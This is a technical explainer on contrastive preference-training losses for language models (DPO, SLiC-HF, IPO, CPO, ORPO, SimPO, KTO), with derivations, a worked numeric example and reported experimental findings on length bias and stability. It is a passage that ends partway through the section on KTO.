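# Contrastive preference losses beyond DPO, and how the choice of response pairs shapes what a language model learns

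## Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Contrastive preference methods train a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers usually apply these methods late in a chat model's training, once it can follow instructions, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a very good one.

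The best-known contrastive preference loss is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Before DPO, developers usually used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to improve a model from comparisons. They trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. DPO aims at the same goal with one loss function and no reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert credits DPO with starting an academic movement, though only after people worked out that it needs surprisingly low learning rates.

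### The probability of a whole response

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these, one factor per token:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

The letter π stands for the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means the language model in training. The product of many token probabilities quickly becomes tiny, so it is standard to work with logarithms (natural ones throughout), which turn the product into a sum. If a response has forty tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, each token contributes about −1 to the sum. The response then has a log-probability of about −40, or a probability of roughly 4 in a billion billion. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable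 response. Each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use a response's log-probability. The developer collects good responses and minimises −log π(y|x) over them, which raises the probability of each token in each response. This trains the model to imitate good responses, but the loss has no term for bad ones.

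### What a negative example adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers alone can also make bad answers more likely. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the good answers gain something else must lose, but that need not be the bad answers. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of dialogues with human preference labels. The log-probability of the rejected responses, which were never training targets, rose alongside that of the preferred ones and sometimes exceeded it. They attribute this to SFT moving the model towards dialogue in general, which includes bad replies. The result comes from one small model and one dataset, but the cause lies in the SFT loss, which has no term for the rejected response.

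The obvious way to learn from a preference pair is to raise log π for the good response and lower it for the bad one, but this fails. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, but it can fall without limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, point out that an objective made only of such negative terms is unbounded below and specifies no target, so an optimiser can keep lowering the bad response's probability forever without any indication of what to write instead. Rafailov and colleagues tried the two-sided method, known as unlikelihood training, as a baseline. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then "when when when when" for line after line. They attributed this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities and dropped the baseline from their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

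*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, observes that an objective with only positive examples is bounded and therefore stable, but that it also encourages the model to stay close to the distribution its training data came from. This limits how far training can get before it needs fresh samples. A useful method needs negative examples and a way to keep their effect bounded.

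### From preferences to a loss

DPO gets both out of a derivation that starts somewhere else, with a statistical model of how people choose. Write y⁺ for the chosen response (the preferred one) and y⁻ for the rejected response, and call the two together with their prompt a preference pair. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

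P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)] = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a reward gap of 2 gives about 0.88.

The second ingredient is the goal that RLHF pursues. The policy should write responses with high reward, but it should not drift too far from a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy that the developer usually takes just before preference training starts. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the responses that the policy writes. That difference of logs is the log-ratio, and it measures how far training has moved the probability of one response. For each prompt, the objective is to maximise

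average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is a positive constant that sets the price of drifting. The penalty has a practical purpose. A reward model is only accurate on text like the text it learnt from, and without a penalty the policy could also collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by taking the reference model and multiplying the probability of each response by exp(r/β):

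π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π_r and negative otherwise, so π_r maximizes the objective.

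That had been known for some time, and it was not much use, because nobody can sum over every possible response to get Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must be

r(x, y) = β · [log π_r(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

and Bradley-Terry only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in quantities that a computer can get by running two language models on two pieces of text. Replace the optimal policy with the policy in training, take the negative log of the probability that it assigns to the observed preference, and the result is the DPO loss:

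loss = −log σ( β · log-ratio of y⁺ − β · log-ratio of y⁻ )

β times the log-ratio is the implicit reward of a response, and the quantity inside σ, chosen minus rejected, is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the change of variables gives nothing up. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy, and every such class of rewards contains exactly one member that β times a log-ratio can express.

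The two routes share an optimum if the labels follow Bradley-Terry and the data cover the responses that matter. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the optimum can be quite different for pairs built in other ways. Even when the optimum is shared, finite training may not reach it, but early experiments were encouraging. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward at every level of KL divergence than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the task, even when PPO had access to the true reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters.

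### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

The gradient shows what a training step does with a pair:

gradient = −β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

Each gradient descent step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) scales the step. It is the probability that the policy, read as a reward model, currently gives to the wrong ordering, so it is close to one when the implicit rewards strongly favor the rejected response and close to zero when they strongly favor the chosen one. The unlikelihood baseline has no such factor, and Rafailov and colleagues take its collapse as evidence that the weighting matters.

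Suppose a chosen response has 40 tokens and a rejected one has 20, training has begun, and β is 0.1, the default in the original experiments.

| | Tokens | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 40 | −40 | −42 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | 20 | −33 | −30 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474, and the weight on the gradient is σ(−0.5) = 0.378. The loss on this pair has fallen since the first step of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical. At that step, every pair had log-ratios of zero, a loss of log 2 = 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the margin would be −0.5 and the weight would be 0.622.

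In this example, the policy's log-probabilities are −33 for the rejected response and −40 for the chosen one. The rejected response is therefore still e⁷, or about 1,100, times as probable, though much of that gap comes from its being half as long. DPO counts the pair as correctly ordered because the loss measures change from the reference model, under which the rejected response was e¹², or about 160,000, times as probable. A positive margin therefore does not mean that the model is more likely to generate the chosen response than the rejected one.

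β sets how much movement is enough. With β at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same log-ratios give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of only 0.076, and this pair has little left to contribute. With β at 0.1 the weight stays high for longer and the policy travels further from the reference.

If the log-ratios are instead −5 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one, the difference is still 5, so the margin is still 0.5, the loss 0.474 and the weight 0.378. But the chosen response is now about 150 times less probable than it was under the reference model. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show more generally in *Unintentional Unalignment* that lowering the loss only requires widening this difference, so the chosen response can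 lose probability while training appears to go well.

The chosen and rejected terms have the same weight in the gradient, but their effects on the model can differ. To measure these effects separately, Wang and colleagues took the responses a model wrote at the end of DPO training and computed, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the gradient pointed towards or away from them. They trained Pythia-2.8B on the public preference dataset UltraFeedback. On prompts like those in training, most of the push towards the final responses came from the chosen half, and the rejected half had no clear direction. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, the chosen half initially pointed towards the final responses and the rejected half away from them, but later the two swapped roles. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late shift. Wang and colleagues suggest that negative examples may help DPO generalise to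 unfamiliar prompts better than SFT does. This is still a guess, because both models are small and the method measures only the direction of training, not whether the final responses are good.

### Why this is contrastive learning, and what is left to choose

Contrastive learning is older than preference training and comes mostly from work on images. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) sets out the standard form, which has an anchor item, one positive that belongs with it and several negatives that do not. Each score is exponentiated, and the loss is the negative log of the positive's share of the total. With a single negative, that share is exactly σ(positive score − negative score). If the score is the implicit reward, the formula is the DPO loss, a resemblance that *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024) spells out for models that take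 images as input. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) describes DPO as in effect a classification loss over positive and negative pairs, because someone has labeled one of the two items as the positive and training adjusts the model's scores to match that label. In image work the negatives are often other pictures, which are easy to get and look nothing like the anchor. In preference training the negative is another answer to the same prompt and may be a decent one, and someone has to choose where it comes from.

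That leaves a designer with two choices, the loss and the pairs. Razin and colleagues write the losses for a group of methods as a decreasing function of log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x). DPO is one case, and the function includes the reference model. Other methods change the score, weight the two responses differently or add an SFT term. For the choice of pairs, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give data strategy its own branch in their classification of the field.

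The original recipe was to sample two responses from the reference model and have people label which they preferred. In practice, many developers reuse public datasets of responses written by other models. Rafailov and colleagues advise these developers to run SFT on the chosen responses first, so that the reference model resembles the data. Responses are on-policy if they come from the model in training or a recent version of it, and off-policy otherwise. Pairs also differ in their quality gap, which is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one according to a stated judge. The DPO formula takes neither the source of the responses nor the quality gap as an input. A rejected response could be a careless human draft, a sample from a weaker model, or a copy of the chosen response with one wrong digit, and the loss would be the same 0.474 if the log-probabilities matched.

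## Losses that compare two responses: SLiC-HF, IPO, CPO, ORPO and SimPO

DPO scores each response by β times its log-ratio, then applies a penalty, −log σ(margin), to the margin between the two scores. Other pairwise losses change the score or the penalty, and several add an imitation term, which is the ordinary SFT loss on a good response. The penalty sets how hard training pushes on a pair and when it stops. The score determines which pairs count as wrongly ordered, and the biggest change to it was dropping the reference model.

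The comparison affects the policy only through the margin between the two scores, whatever the penalty. The slope of the penalty at the current margin determines how strongly a training step pushes the scores apart or, in some losses, back together. Most of the differences between the losses come from where that slope reaches zero.

### SLiC-HF: a penalty that stops

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) appeared at about the same time as DPO and had a similar motive. RLHF with PPO keeps reward and value networks in memory alongside the policy and has to generate text during training, which makes it slow and hard to tune. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced all this with

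loss = max(0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x)) − λ · log π(y_target|x)

The first part is a hinge loss that scores each response by its log-probability, with no reference model. The slope is constant until the chosen response leads by δ. Beyond that, the penalty is zero and the pair adds no gradient to this part. The second part, weighted by λ, trains the model to imitate a target text, which can be the original SFT answer or the best of several samples from the model. It serves the same purpose as RLHF's KL penalty but doesn't need a second copy of the weights.

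In the example from the previous section, the chosen response has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and the rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −33. With δ = 1, the value used in the original experiments, the hinge loss is 1 + 40 − 33 = 8. If the rejected response's log-probability doesn't change, training has to raise the chosen one's from −40 to −32 before the loss reaches zero. But the chosen response's tokens are already more probable on average, and its total log-probability is lower only because it is twice as long.

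SLiC-HF also had trouble with length. Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. When they trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the comparison loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and their length never converged. Training converged when they sampled summaries from their own SFT model and used a separate ranking model to pick the pairs. They suspected the first approach failed because the other models' summaries were too unlike their own model's.

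Even the unstable version, stopped at its best checkpoint, beat human-written summaries 83% of the time. A model given further SFT on only the preferred summaries from the same data beat them 52% of the time. This is decent evidence that negative examples help, though the judge was a ranking model trained on the same comparisons, and the SLiC-HF summaries were longer than the SFT ones (41 words on average against 31).

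### IPO: a target for the margin

DPO's loss flattens as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero, and a larger margin always lowers it a little more. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued that this incentive can cancel the KL penalty that DPO is supposed to apply.

If everyone prefers one response to the other, the Bradley-Terry model can only match that probability of 1 with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then never writes the rejected response, however strong the penalty for drifting from the reference model. This can happen even when people's preferences are not unanimous, because the labels may still be. If 80% of people would prefer the chosen response, three labellers will all agree on it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a single labeller's choice is always unanimous. Azar and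 colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less because its reward model underfits and never assigns infinite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

Their repair starts from a more general objective, which is to maximise

average of Ψ(probability that y beats an opponent) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here τ has the same role as β in RLHF, the opponent is another response to the same prompt, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, then Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. That function is very steep near 1, so going from a 99% to a 99.6% chance of winning raises it about as much as going from 50% to 73%.

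Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead. The reward of a response is then just its chance of beating an opponent, which lies between 0 and 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the same reward with opponents drawn from the reference model, while Azar and colleagues allow other sources. Two rewards can differ by at most 1, so under the optimal policy two log-ratios can differ by at most 1/τ. The loss that follows, apart from a constant factor, is

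loss = ( log-ratio of y⁺ − log-ratio of y⁻ − 1/(2τ) )²

The 2 appears because each labeled pair counts twice, once in each order. The target for the difference in log-ratios is 1/τ when the winner comes first and zero when the loser does. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between these targets, at 1/(2τ).

DPO and IPO have different optima when there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the labels always favor the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 1 at every τ. IPO's gives it σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three ranked options. DPO put all the probability on the top-ranked option at every τ they tried, while strong regularisation kept IPO's policy close to the reference. All their experiments were on toy problems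 like these, and they left language models to future work.

IPO's gradient has the same direction as DPO's, but its weight is proportional to the distance left to the target. In the running example the log-ratios are +2 and −3, so the difference is 5. With τ = 0.1 the target is 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5, so the loss is exactly 0 and the pair contributes no gradient. DPO with β = 0.1 still gives this pair a weight of 0.378 and will keep widening the gap.

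If the gap between the two responses' log-ratios exceeds the target, IPO's gradient changes sign and narrows the gap. This bounds the policy, but every pair gets the same target, so a pair with one label gets 1/(2τ) whether the choice was obvious or nearly random.

The target is also relative to the reference model, which causes a different problem. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that under a perfectly trained IPO policy, the gap between two responses equals the reference model's gap plus a constant. The example pair therefore has a loss of zero even though the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. The reference model puts the rejected response ahead by 12 log units, so reversing the order would require a target above 12, and thus a τ below about 0.042. That would also loosen the restraint on every other pair.

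*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO shares a weakness with DPO. Both losses control the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but not how far either probability moves from its value under the reference model.

IPO is useful to theorists because its optimum has an exact formula. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO because this formula separates the influence of the reference model from that of the responses the labellers compared. A response's reward is its probability of being preferred to the responses it is compared with, so changing those responses can change the reward even if nobody's preferences change.

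### Label smoothing: allowing for mistakes

Another way to stop DPO's margin from growing forever is to assume that some labels are wrong. Suppose a fraction ε of labels point the wrong way. Label-smoothed DPO, also known as conservative DPO, keeps DPO's score and mixes in a little of the loss for the opposite label:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(margin) − ε · log σ(−margin)

The weight on the gradient becomes σ(−margin) − ε, which is DPO's weight minus the assumed error rate. It reaches zero when the policy, read as a reward model, gives the label a probability of 1 − ε, and turns negative beyond that point. With ε = 0.1, the margin settles at log 9, or about 2.2. If β is also 0.1, that is a log-ratio difference of about 22, so the policy can still move a long way. The example pair, with a margin of 0.5, has a loss of 0.524 and a weight of 0.278, compared with a loss of 0.474 and a weight of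 0.378 under plain DPO.

The correction treats an obviously right label and a doubtful one as equally likely to be wrong, and the developer has to guess ε. It also doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and a mislabeled pair still pushes the model in the wrong direction at the start of training.

Written with m for the margin in each loss's own score, the four penalties are:

| Loss | Score | Penalty | Where the push ends |
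|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × log-ratio | −log σ(m) | Never, but it fades |
| Label-smoothed DPO | β × log-ratio | −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m) | m = log((1 − ε)/ε), then it reverses |
| IPO | Log-ratio | (m − 1/(2τ))² | m = 1/(2τ), then it reverses |
| SLiC-HF | Log-probability | max(0, δ − m) | m = δ, and stays at zero |

### Dropping the reference model

DPO has to run the reference model on every response as well as the policy. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, say this doubles both the memory for model weights and the processing time. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured a smaller difference in *SimPO*. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without a reference took about 20% less time and 10% less peak memory than a standard DPO implementation. They add that DPO could match the memory figure if developers ran the reference model over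 the data separately, though this was not standard practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory for the extra copy at 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters.

The other complaint is that DPO's margin depends on a reference model, which isn't used when the trained policy generates a response. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO and tested it on its own training pairs. In almost half of the pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

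RRHF ("rank responses to align human feedback"), which compares responses without a reference model, came out in April 2023, before DPO. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, collected several responses to each prompt from the model itself, other models and people, and ranked them with a reward model. They scored each response by its average log-probability per token. For every two responses, the ranking loss was the amount by which the worse one outscored the better one, or zero if the order was right. This is a hinge loss with δ = 0. They left out a margin because it took time to tune and the results were good without one. The full loss also included an imitation term on the best response. On the example pair the averages are −1 and −1.65, so the ranking loss is already zero, as it would be with a much smaller gap. The trained models' rewards ended up close to the best reward among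 the sampled responses, so the quality of the samples roughly limited how good the models could become.

### CPO: a uniform reference and an imitation term

Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) comes from machine translation, where SFT trains a model to copy human translations that are not always the best available. Xu and colleagues compared human translations into English in a well-regarded dataset with those of ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. One automatic quality estimator scored ALMA's version higher 73% of the time, and another did so 60% of the time. Copying the human text would therefore limit the model, and it would not teach the model to avoid translations that are nearly right but leave something out.

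For each sentence they took the human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA, and scored all three with both estimators. The best became the chosen response and the worst the rejected one, even though the worst was often quite good. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β · log π(y⁺|x) − β · log π(y⁻|x) ) − log π(y⁺|x)

The comparison term is DPO with a uniform reference model, which gives every response the same probability, so the reference terms cancel. Xu and colleagues prove that this term is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss whose reference model is an ideal policy that already matches the preferred data. The theorem does not cover the usual case, in which the reference model is the SFT model that training starts from.

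The KL divergence from a uniform reference is a constant minus the policy's entropy, so with this reference the RLHF objective favors both high reward and high randomness. Only the reward favors fluent text. Xu and colleagues add the imitation term to keep the policy close to the preferred translations, and they derive it from a limit on the KL divergence between the two.

On the example pair with β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−40 + 33) = −0.7 and the comparison term is 1.103. That is more than twice DPO's loss on the same pair, because CPO treats the pair as wrongly ordered. The imitation term is 40. Loss values of different kinds do not compare well, but the imitation term also has the larger effect on the gradients. The comparison term multiplies the gradient of each log-probability by β · σ(0.7) = 0.067, while the imitation term multiplies that of the chosen response by 1. With the formula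 as written, the upward push on the chosen response is about 16 times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one, so CPO at this setting is close to SFT on the best translation, with a small correction from the comparison term.

The comparison term sums log-probabilities over tokens, which makes it sensitive to response length. This does little harm in translation, where two versions of a sentence tend to have similar lengths, but chat answers can differ by hundreds of tokens. When Meng and colleagues used CPO to train a Mistral chat model, its answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark were 48% longer than those of the same model trained with SimPO. In their runs from a base Mistral model, however, the two methods produced answers of almost the same length.

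### ORPO: preference learning during SFT

DPO usually needs an SFT model to start from. Hong and colleagues built Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) to combine SFT and preference training in one stage, by adding a mild penalty for the rejected response to the ordinary SFT loss.

Let P(y) be the exponential of the average log-probability per token, in other words the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The odds of a response are P(y)/(1 − P(y)), and

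loss = SFT loss on y⁺ − λ · log σ( log odds(y⁺) − log odds(y⁻) )

For the example pair, P is e⁻¹ = 0.368 for the chosen response and e⁻¹·⁶⁵ = 0.192 for the rejected one. The odds are 0.582 and 0.238, their logs differ by 0.895, and the comparison term is 0.342. ORPO, unlike CPO, counts this pair as correctly ordered. *RainbowPO* (2024) compares the two methods and finds that both drop the reference model and add an SFT term, but only ORPO normalises for length.

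Hong and colleagues describe the odds as how much more likely the model is to produce a response than not to produce it, but P is the average probability per token, not the probability of the whole response. The chosen response in the example has a whole-response probability of e⁻⁴⁰. If P were that small, 1 − P would be practically 1 and the odds ratio would be practically the same as a ratio of probabilities, so using odds makes a difference only because P is an average.

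The gradient of the comparison term has a weight that shrinks as the odds favor the chosen response, much like DPO's. It also multiplies the gradient of each response's average log-probability by 1/(1 − P), which grows with P, from 2 when P is 0.5 to 10 when P is 0.9. A rejected response that is very predictable to the model therefore gets an especially strong push downwards. Hong and colleagues write the opposite, that this factor amplifies the gradient when P is low.

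The comparison term is multiplied by a small weight, λ. Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for their best-known models, which are based on Mistral 7B, so in the example the comparison adds 0.034 to an SFT loss of 1 per token. They argue that a minor penalty is enough. If they are right, ORPO is safe and needs little compute, but it depends heavily on the chosen responses being worth copying. Skipping the separate SFT stage may also worsen results, since Meng and colleagues got better results from ORPO when they started from an SFT model than from a base model.

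### SimPO: average log-probability and a required margin

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops both the reference model and the imitation term. Its score is β times the average log-probability per token. With |y| for the number of tokens,

loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Meng and colleagues wanted training to reward the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be roughly the average log-probability. The argument fits beam search, which compares whole candidate texts and often ranks them by this average. It fits sampling less well, because a sampler draws one token at a time and never compares averages. Meng and colleagues sampled the answers for their own AlpacaEval 2 tests. They hypothesize that DPO underperforms because its training reward does not match the average log-probability, and SimPO's success does not settle whether they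 are right.

The constant γ is the target margin. The SimPO paper describes it as ensuring that the chosen response leads by at least γ, but the loss does not force any pair to reach that margin. It is also softer than the δ in a hinge loss, because pairs that pass γ still contribute to training. When the lead is exactly γ, the loss is log 2 and the weight is 0.5, as for a DPO pair at the start of training. The weight then shrinks gradually as the lead grows.

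With β = 2 and γ = 1, the averages of −1 and −1.65 in the example give a lead of 2 × 0.65 = 1.3. Subtracting γ leaves 0.3, so the loss is 0.554 and the weight is 0.426. Without γ the loss would be 0.241 and the weight 0.214, so the target margin doubles the weight on a pair that is already in the right order. β has to be much larger than in DPO because differences between averages are small. Meng and colleagues recommend values from 2 to 2.5, but they used 10 when they relabeled the data with a stronger reward model.

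As SimPO's target margin γ increased, the trained model ordered more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger values of γ also lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses. A model can therefore get better at ranking responses while the responses it writes get worse. There is no formula for the best γ, and the values used ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across four training set-ups.

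### Why divide by length?

In the example, CPO scores the chosen response 7 log units below the rejected one because it compares totals, while SimPO scores it 0.65 higher because it compares per-token averages. With summed scores, a long chosen response tends to start with the lower score, and training has to raise the probability of its tokens to make up the difference. A short chosen response tends to start with the higher score, so training has little to change.

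Training with summed scores tends to produce longer answers, even though short texts have higher totals. Pairs with long chosen responses have the largest penalties, so the policy learns to give high probabilities to the tokens of long texts. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the correlation between the length of held-out responses and their average log-probability was 0.82, against 0.34 with the division in place. The model trained without the division often wrote long, repetitive text.

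Removing the division by length lowered answer quality, measured by the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a base Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for a chat model. Setting the target margin γ to zero lowered it less, to 16.8% and 30.9%. The division by length therefore matters more than the target margin in SimPO, although the ablation used only one family of models.

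DPO does not divide by length, but its reference model partly corrects for it. A long response has a low total log-probability under both models, and most of that cancels in the log-ratio. The cancellation is incomplete because a long response has more tokens whose probabilities can change. In the same test, DPO's correlation was 0.59, which falls between the values for the two versions of SimPO.

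Averaging also changes how much each token contributes to the gradient. DPO gives every token the same weight regardless of response length, so longer responses produce larger updates. SimPO gives each response the same total weight, split equally among its tokens, so a token in the 40-token chosen response gets half the weight of one in the 20-token rejected response. The tokens in a single bad step of a very long answer therefore receive little correction.

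The average can also misrank responses. Suppose the rejected response had 20 more tokens that the model could predict almost with certainty, such as a stock closing paragraph. Its total would still be about −33, but its average would rise from −1.65 to −0.83, above the chosen response's −1, even though the added text makes the answer no better. Dividing by length removes the direct penalty on long responses, but the score still depends on how predictable their contents are. The policy can also still learn to favour long answers if the labellers usually preferred them.

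### What restrains the policy without a reference

The most common replacement for the reference model is an imitation term, which SLiC-HF, RRHF, CPO and ORPO all have. A KL penalty keeps the policy near the model it started from, while an imitation term pulls it towards particular texts, even if they are mediocre. If the term is strong enough, it also prevents the chosen response from losing probability.

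SimPO has neither. Meng and colleagues credit its stability to small learning rates, varied data and large models' general tendency to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They trained SimPO for a single pass through the data, with learning rates at least 20 times smaller than their SFT learning rate. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on held-out chosen responses, stayed fairly small. Raising β reduced it further, although for the base Mistral model a lower β gave better answers along with more drift. They suggest that staying close to a weak model has little benefit.

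They also concede that training with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text degenerates, though they did not see this with proper tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly states that γ and length normalisation only partly replace the reference model, and that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive.

Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, give some idea of how well each restraint protects an ability that the preference training did not aim to improve. Meng and colleagues started from a Llama 3 chat model that solved 68.7% of the problems. After training with the four losses that have an imitation term, the model solved between 64.6% and 67.4%. It solved 50.7% after SimPO and 49.8% after DPO. In a later run, adding an SFT term to SimPO raised the score from 55.7% to 64.1%.

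The pattern was similar for a base Llama 3 model but not for Mistral. RRHF cut a base Mistral model's score from 28.1% to 4.8% despite its imitation term, and for the Mistral chat model all the methods ended within a few points of each other. The drops in score under DPO are more surprising, because its formula contains the reference model. However, DPO uses the reference only on the responses in its dataset, and only through the difference between two log-ratios, so it does not directly constrain how the policy answers a mathematics problem.

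## Losses that score responses singly or in groups: KTO, NCA and InfoNCA

The losses described so far compare two answers to the same prompt, but a lot of feedback doesn't come in that form. A user may click thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer, a program may pass or fail its tests, or a model may give each of four answers a score out of ten. Developers can turn some of this feedback into pairs, but pairs keep only the order of the ratings, and a thumbs-down on a prompt's only answer can't be paired.

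### KTO: one response and a label

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single responses labeled desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed it in *KTO* after a surprising result with a simplified, offline version of PPO. They gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, and the resulting models matched DPO's at every size except the largest, 30 billion parameters. This suggested that a good-or-bad label might be enough.

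They took the shape of the loss from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. People measure an outcome against a reference point, become less sensitive to changes further from that point, and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. KTO puts the log-ratio where the theory has money, and a logistic curve where it has a power curve, which is numerically unstable in training:

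value = λ_D · σ( β · (log-ratio − z₀) ) for a desirable response

value = λ_U · σ( β · (z₀ − log-ratio) ) for an undesirable response

loss = λ − value

Here z₀ is the reference point, and λ is λ_D or λ_U depending on the label. Adding λ to the loss only makes it non-negative.

If u is the quantity inside σ, KTO's gradient weights each response by β · λ · σ(u) · σ(−u), which is largest when the log-ratio equals z₀ and shrinks as the log-ratio moves away from z₀ in either direction. KTO therefore gives little weight to the examples that the policy gets most wrong, whereas DPO weights such pairs most heavily. With β = 0.1, a desirable response whose log-ratio is 50 below z₀ gets about one thirty-eighth of the maximum weight. This helps if the label was a mistake, but if the response is good and merely hard to learn, KTO may never learn it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of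 underfitting and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the shape of KTO's value function mattered in their tests. When they trained a Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback and replaced the value function with log σ, which like DPO's loss keeps a large gradient on examples the model gets badly wrong, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. KTO's link to human psychology is loose. Both λ values are 1 by default, which removes loss aversion, and the recommended settings weight gains at least as heavily as losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge monetary gambles.

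### The reference point and the weights

In theory, z₀ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. A desirable response then counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability more than it has raised the probability of the policy's typical output.

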